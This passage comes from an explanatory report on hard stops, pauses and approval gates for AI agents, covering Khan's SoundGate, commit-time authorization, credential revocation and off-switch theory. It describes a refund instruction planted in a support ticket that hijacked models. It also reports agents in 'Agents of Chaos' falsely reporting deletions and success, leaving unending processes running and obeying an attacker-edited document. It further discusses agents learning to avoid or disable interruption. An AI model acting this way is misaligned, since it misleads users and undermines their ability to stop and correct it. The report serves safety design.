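Khan next let four models drive real LangGraph runs on three tasks chosen because they provoke the pattern. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went through during the approval pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama for 56, Claude for 26 and DeepSeek for none. The action went through every time a model combined it with the approval request. This is unsurprising because the test workflow puts the two calls on parallel branches, and LangGraph had already let the action through in all 577 earlier trials of that arrangement. The runs therefore measure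 how often models combine the calls, and they provide no evidence that an action behind its own gate would get past it.

The pattern was much rarer on more natural tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks for shops and airlines. Of the 71 replies that contained a consequential call, none combined it with a harmless lookup. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o put two or more consequential calls in one reply in 9 of its 52 cases, while Claude never did. On tasks that need two such actions, such as releasing software and telling people about it, GPT-4o issued both at once in all 500 runs. The rate depends heavily on the task, and Khan calls the gap in everyday use "latent".

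A hostile message can make the dangerous combination far more common. When Khan planted a refund instruction in a customer's support ticket, GPT-4o responded with that combination in 95 runs out of 100, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. This result is more relevant to an inbox agent than the reassuring one from τ-bench, because an inbox agent reads mail from strangers every morning.

Khan also found 13 public reports of such faults from users of these frameworks: six of double execution, two of failed cancellation and five of trouble with parallel approvals. None of those five describes an action that went through while someone was still deciding. Khan suggests that users may not notice when this happens, but for now the evidence from ordinary use is stronger for double execution and failed cancellation.

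### A gate outside the agent

Khan argues that if an approval request pauses only one branch, a framework that runs actions in parallel has only three options. It can run the actions one at a time, which is slower, let the neighbouring actions go ahead, or have something outside the schedule hold each action at its commit point until there is a decision.

Khan's repair, SoundGate, takes the third option. It is a small program that runs separately from the agent. Before a tool acts, its code sends SoundGate the name of the run, a key that identifies the action, and a note of whether the action needs approval. The tool goes ahead only if the answer is "release". SoundGate applies its rules in a fixed order:

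1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If this run has already had a release for the same key, refuse the duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it until someone decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

In the example of the message with the large attachment, the user cancels the run at 7:04:10 while the thread is still preparing the message. The thread continues and submits it at 7:04:13, but the first rule blocks it. Some work is wasted, but nothing leaves the mailbox. If SoundGate had released the message at 7:04:09, the cancellation would have come too late to stop it.

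The second rule stops the duplicate agenda only if the repeated action carries the same key as the original, so it doesn't work when the harness generates a new key for every attempt.

With SoundGate in place, none of the failures recurred in any of the six frameworks, and the 1,200 live runs produced no leaks. In 20 customer-service conversations of 30 to 40 seconds, SoundGate released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of only 1.1 milliseconds. Saving every decision to disk before answering raises the delay to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Khan also checked the gate's logic with mathematical proof and random testing, which exposed two bugs, including one that could have released the same action twice.

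At 1.1 milliseconds per check, the inbox agent could submit forty newsletters one by one with a total delay of 44 milliseconds, and a stop after the twenty-fifth would save the other fifteen. If the agent submits the whole batch as a single action, the gate checks only once, and a stop that arrives after that check saves none of them.

SoundGate covers only the actions that pass through it, and a tool that a developer forgot to connect will act as before. Khan has the operating system block every network destination except the gate, so that a forgotten tool produces an error on first use instead of acting unnoticed. File changes and messages between local programs need further restrictions, which Khan also built. All of these restrictions depend on Linux, and Khan did not test an equivalent for other systems.

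### Approvals that lapse before the action

A person may also change their mind between approving an action and its commit point, or the facts behind the approval may change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories about faults that the makers of three agent products had since fixed. In 12, the approval did not cover what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after a change, such as someone rewriting the approved script.

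Santos-Grueiro proposes a check at the commit point itself, called commit-time authorization. An action may go ahead only if a single approval passes five tests:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it rested on are still true.
- Any earlier work it depends on is complete.
- The action matches the approved one in target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled the branch of work it belongs to.

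All five tests must hold for the same approval. For example, a user approves a reply to an e-mail thread, and then a new message arrives. The user approves a second reply that takes the message into account, but withdraws that approval a moment later. A program that checks each test separately could count the first approval as in force, although it predates the new message, and the withdrawn approval as based on the current thread. It could then send a reply that no valid approval covers. In symbols, for approvals J and tests s, the rule is ∃J ∀s valid(J, s), but the faulty program checks only the weaker ∀s ∃J valid(J, s).

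Leaving this check to the model worked badly. Five models received the authorization rule in their instructions and then lost permission partway through a task. When they received timely notice of the change, the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, and the Qwen and Gemma models avoided fewer. Without notice, all five usually went ahead, even when they had a tool that would have revealed the change.

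A check in the receiving service did better. In 12 coding tasks, someone silently revoked the agent's permission to publish its work. A service that only checked whether the files were unchanged accepted all 12 publications, while one with the full check accepted none. In 11 of the 12 tasks, the agent then published to a test site that the instructions named as a fallback and that it had separate permission to use. The check added less than a millisecond on average.

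Like Khan's gate, it covers only the actions that pass through it, and only the facts that someone has thought to list.

### Work that outlives the run

Even a perfect gate on the user's computer cannot stop work that the agent has already sent to someone else's computer. For example, a travel agent program might reserve a hotel room and queue a message asking a booking service to confirm it. The user then stops the agent. The harness acknowledges the cancellation, the program exits, and the user revokes its access token, the digital key it used to log in. The booking service can still take the message from the queue and confirm the room.

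Zhu and Wang (2026) use a similar case in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* to show that these three signs, even together, do not prove that an agent has stopped.

| Sign | What it establishes | What may still act |
|---|---|---|
| The service acknowledges a cancellation | The service has accepted the request or tried to carry it out | The underlying work, helper agents and messages already passed on |
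| The program exits | One process has ended | Remote tasks, schedules, queues and credentials |
| The service revokes a token | That token no longer works | Credentials derived from it, and work that a service has already accepted |

The proposed remedy has two parts. The first is a recorded cut-off, after which nobody can issue new permissions under the old authority. The second is a fence at every service that can act for the agent, which refuses any action that still relies on that authority. In tests, a late action got through in both runs that used only cancellation and in the one run that used only the cut-off. Fences blocked it in four runs, two of them ordinary, one after a restart and one with an outdated process still running. The tests used simulated services. Operators of real services would have to agree to install the fences, which a person with an inbox agent cannot arrange.

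Their three verdicts (stopped, not stopped, and cannot tell) are useful even without the fences. If a service offers no way to check whether it still has work pending, the verdict stays at "cannot tell" however long the user waits. Most products' stop screens would be more accurate if they included "cannot tell" as an option.

### A checklist for a hard stop

These findings suggest seven requirements for a hard stop that covers the whole agent.

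1. Enforce it outside the model. Yue's stop messages reached the model as conversation, and the models in Santos-Grueiro's tests usually carried on after losing permission without notice. Obedience can be a problem too. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. The harness should therefore verify who is giving the order, and the agent should have no means of altering or disabling the control.

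2. Check for the stop at every commit point. According to Joshi, a harness that checks once per step can let a tool slip through, so it should check before every tool start and every request to the model. Developers sometimes choose a gentler setting. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, the manual for an open-source framework, offers cancellation at once, after the model's current reply, or after all current tool calls. The last option leaves the work tidy, but if those calls are archiving forty newsletters, all forty will go. A hard stop needs the first.

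3. Include helper agents and background processes. Ending the main program may leave a slow command running or a helper still at work elsewhere. Each helper should stop and record who stopped it. If the helper also serves another person, Zhu and Wang would let it continue with that person's tasks, but only under that person's permission.

4. Clear whatever is waiting to start. This includes schedules, queued messages, outside signals and retries. Joshi lists a case in which the user presses "Stop" while the harness is waiting to retry a failed request, and the harness treats the stop as one more failure. The software should keep a list of what it has cleared, so that the user can restore the useful schedules later without bringing back the faulty one.

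5. Withdraw the agent's credentials, including any it has passed on, because this works even if the harness is broken. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a system in which revoking one credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, down to those of the helpers. An agent that keeps running can then complete nothing new with a service that has received the revocation. Until the news arrives, it still can.

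6. Refuse actions when in doubt. If the gate has crashed or cannot confirm that an approval is current, the tool should not act. Khan killed SoundGate in the middle of a session, and the next action failed to go through, as it should. After a restart, the gate still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. Useful work stops as well during such an outage, which is usually an acceptable price for irreversible actions.

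7. Report what has already happened. The report should list the actions that committed, those that the stop prevented and those whose outcome nobody knows. Without it, the user cannot tell whether a message needs an apology or still needs sending. The model needs an accurate account too if it is to resume later. Joshi describes harnesses that record an approval request as "denied, do not retry" when in fact the user only stopped the run, which could keep the agent from ever doing a task that the user still wants.

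A stop that covers only one run or schedule needs a shorter list. It should leave the other schedules unchanged, and it cannot withdraw credentials they share.

### Actions that have already committed

Once a gate has released a payment, the gate cannot recall it while waiting for the bank's response. Some actions also take effect in stages. For example, a shop may reserve an amount on a customer's card and collect it later. A stop between the two steps prevents the collection, but the reservation remains until someone cancels it or it expires.

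Undoing such effects requires access to the account, which the agent loses in a thorough hard stop. The user therefore has to make the repairs by hand or give the agent a new permission limited to the repairs listed in the stop report. Restoring the agent's full access would let the original fault continue.

Information is even harder to recover. If the agent has sent a confidential letter to a stranger, the user can delete the copy in the "Sent" folder and revoke every credential, but the stranger still has the letter.

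## What changes when the agent learns from its user

Suppose the inbox agent's user cleared out a year of old messages from their children's school. The agent learned from this and has since archived new school messages as they arrive, including one about an early closure on Friday. The user stops the agent, and the stop works as intended. When the user restarts it on Monday, it archives the next school message too, because the stop didn't change what it had learned.

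An agent that learns from experience might also learn from each stop and, in the worst case, learn to prevent the next one. The risk depends on what changes when the agent learns.

### Updated models and stored text

An agent can learn through changes to its model or by storing text. In the first method, a training program uses feedback, such as a reward or a correction, to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The inbox agent uses the second method, which leaves the model unchanged. A user can find and delete a stored note about school messages, but nobody can find a corresponding line in a model's weights.

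Makers of current consumer agents mostly describe what their agents learn as stored text. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what the software saves to disk, and "there is no hidden state". The agent writes daily notes, and a scheduled background job called "dreaming", which is on by default, moves selected items from them into a long-term file. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes a list of topics that the user can read, edit and delete. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work, shares this list when it runs in the cloud. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says Claude "learns how you work", but explains this as context carried across sessions in a memory the user can view and change.

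There is less evidence for Gemini Spark. Google defines a skill as a set of reusable instructions and additional context, which is stored text. It also lists "Personal Intelligence" among the agent's sources but doesn't explain there how the feature stores its data.

None of these documents describes a model that changes with one user's corrections. A developer could still train its next model on recorded sessions, including those that users stopped. Anything that model learned from them would affect all its users, and no one could remove it by editing the memory their own agent keeps.

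A wrong lesson stored as text may affect the agent's next task on the same day. Anthropic's older memory system updated its summary every 24 hours, while the current one saves topics during a chat and can use them in the next conversation.

Standing permissions and notes are both stored, but the harness applies the permissions, while a note asking the agent to be careful with school messages works only if the model follows it. OpenClaw warns that memory "does not enforce policy" and refers users to approval settings for enforcement.

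### The warehouse robot

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) looks for ways to keep an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. It studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and updates its estimates of which actions bring more reward.

In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for the more important job of carrying in boxes from outside. It rains half the time. When the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, and the robot earns nothing. Leaving aside the unrewarded step of going outside, outdoor work earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. Because this is less than 0.6, the robot learns to stay in and sort boxes. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but has taught it to avoid the more important job. A more capable agent might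 instead protect its reward by disabling the off button.

An agent is safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns to act as it should if nobody were ever going to interrupt it again. The formal definition compares two values at each time t in the interrupted history. V\* is the value of the best possible behaviour from then on without interruptions, and V is the value of what the agent has learned, also without interruptions. The strong version of the definition requires the gap to vanish:

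V\*(t) − V(t) → 0 as t → ∞

In the warehouse, the shutdown is an event in the robot's surroundings, like the rain, and almost any learning algorithm would take it into account. Orseau and Armstrong's first change is to have the interruption temporarily replace the robot's own choice of action, so the algorithm records that the robot went outside and stood still.

Whether this is enough depends on the algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard ones, and both keep a table, Q, of the estimated value of each action a in each situation s. After every step they move one entry of the table towards a target:

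- Q-learning: r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next situation s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next

Here r is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the robot has just gone outside, so r = 0, and the table gives 1 for carrying a box and 0 for standing still. With γ close to 1, the Q-learning target is about 1 whether or not a person then stops the robot, because the formula uses the best available action. The Sarsa target is about 1 on dry days and 0 on wet days, when the person forces the robot to stand still, so it averages 0.5. As a result, the Sarsa robot stays inside while the Q-learning robot keeps going out.

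A small change fixes Sarsa. In a variant called Safe Sarsa, the learning target uses an action drawn from the robot's uninterrupted behaviour, even if a person forced the robot to do something else.

The mathematical guarantee requires that interruptions sometimes fail. If a person always interrupts the agent in the same situation, the agent may never explore what comes after it. Orseau and Armstrong therefore let an interruption fail at random, with a probability that shrinks towards zero as the agent learns. This is a problem for a hard stop, which the user needs to work the first time.

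Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of keeping a table of values, can all be made safe in this way. Developers use these methods for much of the reinforcement learning they apply to language models. Orseau and Armstrong also thought scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution, because an agent that is switched off every night at 2:00 should put its work in order beforehand.

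### What carries over to an agent that stores notes

These theorems do not apply to the inbox agent, because it has no table of values and receives no reward between Wednesday's run and Thursday's. Any conclusion drawn from them about such agents is inference.

A stop can still end up in the agent's notes. After the user ends a run at 7:04, the model might save "User ended the clean-up early, prefers shorter runs". It might also save "Run the clean-up at 5:00, when nobody interrupts". The second note would have the same effect as the warehouse robot's lesson, without changing the model. None of the makers' documents reports such a case, but the design of a text memory does not prevent it. A harness could reduce the risk by recording stops only in its own log, which the model does not read.

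It would also be a mistake for the agent to learn nothing from being stopped. A user who stops an agent over a school message is usually objecting to what it did, whereas the rain in the box-carrying example had nothing to do with the value of carrying boxes. The harness can handle the stop and the correction separately. It stops the agent at once, without requiring an explanation, and the user writes the correction afterwards. Otherwise the model has to guess why the user stopped it, and it may guess wrong.

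Deleting the records of interrupted runs and learning from the rest is also risky. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted episodes from the training data is likely to introduce its own bias. The same is probably true of notes, since the remaining history would contain only runs that nobody had objected to.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses whether an agent has an incentive to leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide whether to switch it off. The robot aims to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain how much the action is worth to them. The person knows, so their decision to switch the robot off is evidence that the action would have been bad.

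The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose archiving a message is worth +10 if the user wants it archived and −20 if not, and the agent's estimate of the probability that the user wants it archived is p. The expected values are:

- acting at once: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20
- switching off: 0
- deferring to a perfect overseer, who blocks every bad action and no good one: 10p

If the overseer wrongly vetoes 5% of the good actions, deferring yields only 9.5p.

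| p | Best option without deferring | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Gain | Deferring to an overseer who vetoes 5% of good actions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (switching off) | 5 | 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| 0.7 | 1 (acting) | 7 | 6 | 6.65 | 5.65 |
| 0.9 | 7 (acting) | 9 | 2 | 8.55 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (acting) | 9.9 | 0.2 | 9.405 | −0.295 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfect overseer never lowers an agent's expected utility, and raises it whenever the agent considers both a good and a bad outcome possible. Once acting is the best alternative to deferring, the gain in this example is 20(1 − p), the expected damage that the overseer prevents. This gain shrinks as the agent becomes more certain that the action is good.

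With an imperfect overseer, asking for permission can leave the agent worse off. Here, asking and acting without permission are equally good at p = 20/20.5, or about 0.976, and above that the agent does better by acting without permission. This is sometimes reasonable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

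In this model, an agent that is sure of its user's habits has less reason to defer. Months of correct predictions would raise p, but that certainty does harm when it is mistaken. Suppose p is 0.99 but the user wants only 70% of these messages archived. The agent expects a payoff of 9.7 from acting but gets 1 on average, whereas deferring to the imperfect overseer would have brought 6.65. The paper's advice to designers is to represent uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

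Text memories may make overconfidence more likely, although this is also an inference. OpenClaw recommends writing stable preferences as instructions without a date or status. An observation that the user archived seven out of ten school messages could become "Archive school messages", leaving the model without the 70% figure. For notes that affect later actions, however, OpenClaw recommends recording the source, the conditions and when the note expires. A note such as "Archive last year's school messages, inferred from one clear-out in August" would have prevented the mistake with the closure notice.

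### Objections to the model

The model assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this assumption explicit by restating the model as a game of incomplete information, in which the human knows the utility and the robot does not. But a user who sees only a subject line on a phone may know less about the message than an agent that has read all of it. If a user approves everything without looking, the approvals add no information, and deferring to the user has the same result as acting without asking.

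The model also ignores the time and attention the user spends answering questions. Subtracting 1 for each question reduces the gain from a perfect overseer from 2 to 1 at p = 0.9, and turns it into a loss of 0.8 at p = 0.99. This counts against asking about every newsletter, but hardly against asking before an action whose failure would mean a loss far greater than 20.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they analysed a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable its off switch, find out more and then decide for itself. An inbox agent has another source, because it can search years of old mail for signs of what its user wants.

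For current agents, the weakest assumption is probably that the agent calculates expected values and aims to benefit the user. A language model generates text, and whether that text contains a question or a tool call depends on its training and instructions. Nobody has shown that this depends on a calculation like the one in the table. The game therefore describes an incentive that designers could create or remove, and it does not predict how often Claude or OpenClaw will ask. A stop that the harness enforces outside the model works whatever the model's incentives are.

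Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their result complementary to Orseau and Armstrong's, although treating a stop as evidence may seem to conflict with safe interruptibility, in which interruptions should have no lasting effect on what the agent learns. Their result concerns whether an agent lets a person switch it off, while Orseau and Armstrong's concerns whether interruptions disturb its learning. Both matter to the user of an inbox agent, because the stop should always work and the agent should learn from it only what the user meant.

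### Finding the rule before a restart

Before restarting the inbox agent, its user has to find the rule about school messages. Searching the memory list for "school" may miss it, because the agent could have saved the rule as "Archive bulk mail from organisations", which covers the school without naming it.

The rule may also exist in more than one place. OpenClaw loads that day's and the previous day's notes at the start of a new session, so a session started the morning after a mistake can bring the mistake back. If the user deletes a line from the long-term file but leaves the daily notes, the dreaming job might promote the line again. One test for promotion is how often the agent has recalled an item, which is little evidence that the item is accurate. The job excludes material from untrusted sources but accepts the agent's own conclusions, including the rule about school messages.

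The agent could also relearn the same rule from the mailbox, which now contains dozens of school messages that the agent archived. Software that infers habits from the mailbox may count these as the user's own choices. Moving them back to the inbox before the restart would remove this false evidence. This is also an inference, and the risk depends on whether the software records who archived each message.

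*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that an agent's behaviour can persist outside its memory files. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a few OpenClaw agents. Each agent ran on its own isolated virtual machine, had broad permissions and could edit its own instructions. The study documents individual cases and does not estimate how often such failures happen.

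In one case, a researcher objected that an agent called Ash had published his name, and pressed it to delete the names of all the researchers. Ash removed them from its long-term memory and daily logs and reported that the record was gone. A second researcher then noticed that Ash could still identify the first, because the names remained in the text of the current session. Someone who deletes a memory should therefore also end every open session that may contain it. This is harder with Anthropic's Dispatch, the feature for sending tasks to Cowork from a phone, because it keeps a single thread that does not reset.

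A rule can also be stored in a document that the memory only links to. Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the group's chat server and save a link to the document in its memory file. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added "holidays" with special instructions. On one holiday, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. Anyone checking only the memory file would have seen the same link before and after these changes.

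Once started, background processes don't depend on the agent's memory. When a researcher asked Ash to write a timestamp into a file and monitor whether it went out of date, Ash started two scripts with no end condition and reported "Setup Complete!". Asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the two scripts running. In another test, two agents instructed to reply to each other kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the short units of text that models process. One of them also scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely, and wiping either agent's memory would not have removed that job.

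Shapira and colleagues also found that agents repeatedly reported success when the system's state contradicted their reports. A user can ask the agent where the rule is, but should check the answer against the files, settings and running processes.

### Keeping, freezing, rolling back or deleting

Once the agent has stopped, the user can do several things with its learned state.

| Treatment | Effect on the next run | What the user gives up | What happens to the evidence |
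|---|---|---|---|
| Keep it | The agent is likely to repeat the mistake | Nothing | It survives, though later notes may overwrite it |
| Freeze it | The agent works without its memory, or without adding to it | Useful habits or new lessons during the freeze | It survives |
| Roll it back | The agent works from an earlier copy | Everything it has learned since that copy | It survives only if the user first saves the faulty version |
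| Delete one entry | The agent works without that rule, unless another copy exists | One entry | That entry is gone |
| Delete everything | The agent starts from scratch | All its useful habits | Most of it is gone |

Freezing the agent's memory is usually the best first step because the user can reverse it. Anthropic's "Pause memory" keeps what Claude has stored but stops Claude from using it or adding to it. Conversations held during the pause are not added later. A pause can also help the user find where a learned rule is stored. If the agent leaves the next school message in the inbox while its memory is off, the archiving rule was probably in the memory. If it still archives the message, the user can check skills, schedules and mail filters.

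Freezing the memory also withholds useful notes, including any that restrain the agent. The agent won't see a note such as "Never archive anything from the hospital" any more than it sees the faulty rule, so the user should watch the test run. The freeze may also affect more than the agent. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026), users cannot block memory in Cowork while keeping it on in chat.

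To roll back, the user needs a copy of the agent's memory from before the mistake and has to know roughly when the mistake began. If the agent learned the rule on 3 September and the user noticed on 24 September, going back to 2 September also discards three weeks of useful corrections. Users can back up OpenClaw's memory files like any other files. They can also export Claude's memory, though Anthropic still describes importing and exporting memories as experimental. Restoring an old memory file doesn't revert an outside document it links to, such as Ash's constitution. The restored file would contain the same link, so the agent would still read whatever the document's editor had written since.

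Deletion removes the rule most thoroughly, but the labels on the controls can mislead. Anthropic's "Reset memory" permanently erases all memories, including those of separate projects. OpenClaw's "memory reset" command clears the search data derived from the memory files but leaves the files in place. Deleting the conversation in which Claude learned something no longer deletes the memory entry, as it did in Anthropic's older system, so a long-time user could easily get this wrong.

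Deleting a learned rule too early also destroys evidence of what went wrong. The rule's text shows which other messages it may have affected, and its date shows how far back to look. Its source could show whether the agent drew its own conclusion or a stranger planted the rule in an e-mail. Such records are already incomplete. Anthropic's plans for organisations do not log members' edits to their own memories. OpenClaw reports only the latest recorded change to files it excludes as untrusted, and that change may come from a later session than the one that caused the problem. Turning Gemini Spark off deletes the data from its remote browser, so the user may lose a record of what the agent did. Its schedules remain, including any that started those actions, and resume when the user turns it back on.

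One owner in *Agents of Chaos* panicked and took an agent down over what looked like an endless exchange between two agents, but a user had been prompting them every few messages. A saved copy of the agent's state takes little effort to keep and lets the owner restore the agent after this kind of overreaction. The copy should be stored where the agent cannot write. The impostor mentioned earlier got an agent to delete its own files, including its memory, and a backup in the same folder could have been deleted too.

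After saving a copy, the user can usually correct the single faulty entry and leave the rest alone. Replacing the rule is safer than deleting it, because after a deletion the agent could draw the same conclusion again. Anthropic gives similar advice for Claude Tag, an agent for workplace channels, and suggests having Claude record each correction so that it continues to apply. OpenClaw recommends replacing an outdated preference in place, since the model could follow either of two contradictory instructions. The inbox agent's entry could become "Leave all school messages in the inbox". If the agent then needs approval to archive messages during its first few runs, the user can check that it follows the new rule before another closure notice is archived.

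## When to use a hard stop, a pause or a cooldown

A user can take days to correct a rule the agent has learned, but has only seconds to choose how to stop an agent that is doing something wrong. An emergency button therefore needs a default action for people who press it without weighing the options. The obvious choice is a hard stop, and the main alternatives are a pause and a cooldown.

### The case for a hard stop

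The argument for the hard stop has four premises:

1. When users press the button, they do not yet know what caused the problem.
2. A cooldown ends when its time runs out, whether or not anyone has found the cause.
3. The agent then resumes with the same learned state and the same queue of work.
4. Nobody can undo some of the actions it may take next.

If all four conditions hold, a cooldown lets a faulty agent act again before anyone has dealt with the fault, and some of the harm may be permanent.

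The first premise is usually true. Yue spent a minute asking her agent what it was doing, and Knight's staff spent most of 45 minutes looking for their fault. A user who notices a mistake may still not know its cause. An agent might archive a bank letter because of a learned rule, a badly worded instruction or a hostile e-mail. But someone who typed the wrong folder name a moment ago knows what happened, and needs only a pause and a correction.

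The second premise is true by definition, but it matters only if waiting doesn't remove the cause. If an agent keeps retrying because the mail service is overloaded, waiting ten minutes may be enough. A stored rule about bank letters, however, will be the same after ten minutes. Waiting alone also wasn't enough to end the US aviation regulator's grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, which began in March 2019 after two crashes. *The Law of Stop* recounts that the order set no return date and that the regulator lifted it in November 2020 only after specifying the corrections every aircraft needed before it could fly again.

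An open-ended pause, like a hard stop, lasts until a person restarts the agent. But one tap on "Resume" puts a paused agent back in the middle of the task that went wrong, whereas after a hard stop the user has to deliberately start the work again.

The third premise is true of hard stops too, as the agent that went on archiving school messages showed. A hard stop gives the user a chance to check the agent, but the user still has to do the checking. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and set too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. Firefighters later shut down the locomotive because of a fire, and the shutdown cut off the air supply to the air brakes. The train rolled into the town, derailed and caught fire, killing 47 people. Regulators responded with rules on how to secure a train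 after it has stopped. For an agent, the equivalent is to hold its schedules and queued work until someone has examined them. Gulf News likewise advises businesses to check unfinished transactions and scheduled work before a restart.

How much the fourth premise matters depends on what the agent can do. Let q be the probability that something is really wrong, L the loss if the agent then carries on, and c the cost of stopping it for nothing. Stopping is better when qL > (1 − q)c, or:

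q > c / (c + L)

Suppose an unnecessary stop wastes 10 minutes of the user's time. If the worst outcome of a fault is 20 minutes spent retrieving newsletters, stopping makes sense once the probability of a fault exceeds one in three. If the agent might send a confidential letter to a stranger, and the user would spend 1,000 minutes to prevent that, a probability of about 1% is enough. A faint suspicion is therefore enough reason to stop an agent that can make payments, but the user should have stronger evidence before stopping a newsletter sorter. These figures are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that stopping the agent does no damage.

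### What a hard stop can cost

Stopping immediately is often unsafe. An abrupt shutdown of a chemical plant can cause a runaway reaction or release toxic gas, so trained operators shut the plant down in a set sequence. The order grounding the 737 MAX let aircraft already in the air fly on to their next planned landing. On current trains, a passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations the driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

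An agent's harness can similarly finish the smallest safe unit of work and then halt. For an agent that is moving files, the unit might be one file. Someone has to define the unit in advance, because the model under suspicion should not decide how much more it may do. This approach doesn't always work. Some units take an hour, and if the agent is copying private files to a stranger, finishing even one more file adds to the harm.

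Users may also mistake a delayed stop for a broken one. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground. Passengers pulled the alarm, saw little or no response and could not open the doors, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An agent that is finishing a unit of work should immediately confirm the stop and show what it is still doing, or its user may cut the power halfway through.

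False alarms are another drawback, because a stop ends useful work as well as harmful work. The security company Check Point gives the examples of a software migration, a customer's request and a half-written report, according to the Finnish publication ETN. It also warns that users may start to bypass controls that interrupt work too readily. A shutdown could also disrupt critical services that rely on the system, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*.

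Narrower stops reduce this drawback. Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents* (2026) describes a product that revokes one agent's access and leaves the others running. Its maker says the action is reversible. But a narrow stop requires the user to know where the fault is, and by the first premise they usually don't. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raises this objection to CrowdStrike's kill switch, which ends an agent, blocks its relaunch and cuts its network access. Parnes argues that the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop. A user with a few agents can avoid the problem by stopping all of them and then restarting those that are clearly unaffected.

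People may also press a stop button too late or not at all if using it has serious drawbacks. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* treats the manual button as a last resort, which gives users a reason to hesitate. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

People also fail to press stop buttons when they would lose nothing by it, so the drawbacks of stopping can't be the whole explanation. In February 2026, an escalator at a station near Boston trapped a man by his clothing. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone used the stop button within about two minutes. This is only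 one case, but it suggests that familiarity with the control matters too.

A hard stop only has to take away the agent's ability to act, and it is less disruptive if it preserves drafts, logs and a record of the interrupted task. However, the easier it is to restart from that record, the more the hard stop resembles a pause, and the more likely the user is to resume without checking anything.

Some services should continue through a stop. Suppose the agent that tidies the inbox also reminds its user to take heart medication at 8:00. A stop limited to the mailbox would leave the reminder working, and an ordinary phone alarm would still ring if the whole agent were stopped. But if the agent has misread an e-mail from the pharmacy and changed the dose in the reminder, continuing the reminder is dangerous. The user has to compare it with the prescription before restarting it. The stop screen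 should also list the schedules that were cleared, so that the user notices a missing reminder before 8:00.

### Three hard cases

In the first case, an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, and its user notices two minutes later. In the second, an agent has moved 600 of 1,000 files to a new folder when its user suspects a mistake. In the third, an agent starts behaving strangely just after its user goes to sleep.

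| Kind of halt | Payment already submitted | Folder migration half done | Suspicious run at night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | Blocks further payments, but the bank may complete this one | Leaves the files in two places, perhaps with one file incomplete | Ends the run, if a detector can trigger the stop |
| Pause | As above, but the agent may pay again when it resumes | Keeps the list of remaining files | Holds the run until morning, if a detector can trigger the pause |
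| Approval gate | Too late for this payment, but can hold the next one | Useful before the agent deletes the originals | Holds only the actions that need approval |
| Cooldown | The bank may complete the payment in the meantime | Helps if the storage service is overloaded | Lets the run start again before the user wakes |

None of the four can recall the payment. In a similar hypothetical case, Gulf News notes that the business would have to find out whether the payment was pending, completed or still possible to stop. The user should first stop the agent to prevent another payment, then contact the bank directly. Cancelling or refunding the payment is a compensating action, and it may fail because once the money has arrived, getting it back can depend on the recipient.

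Pausing the agent before the bank's reply arrives also risks a duplicate payment, because the model may treat the first one as failed and send it again on resuming. Joshi proposes giving the model distinct messages for actions that did not run, actions that did not finish and actions that nobody refused, so that it does not have to infer what happened. Joshi still lists as open the requirement to tell the model only what is true.

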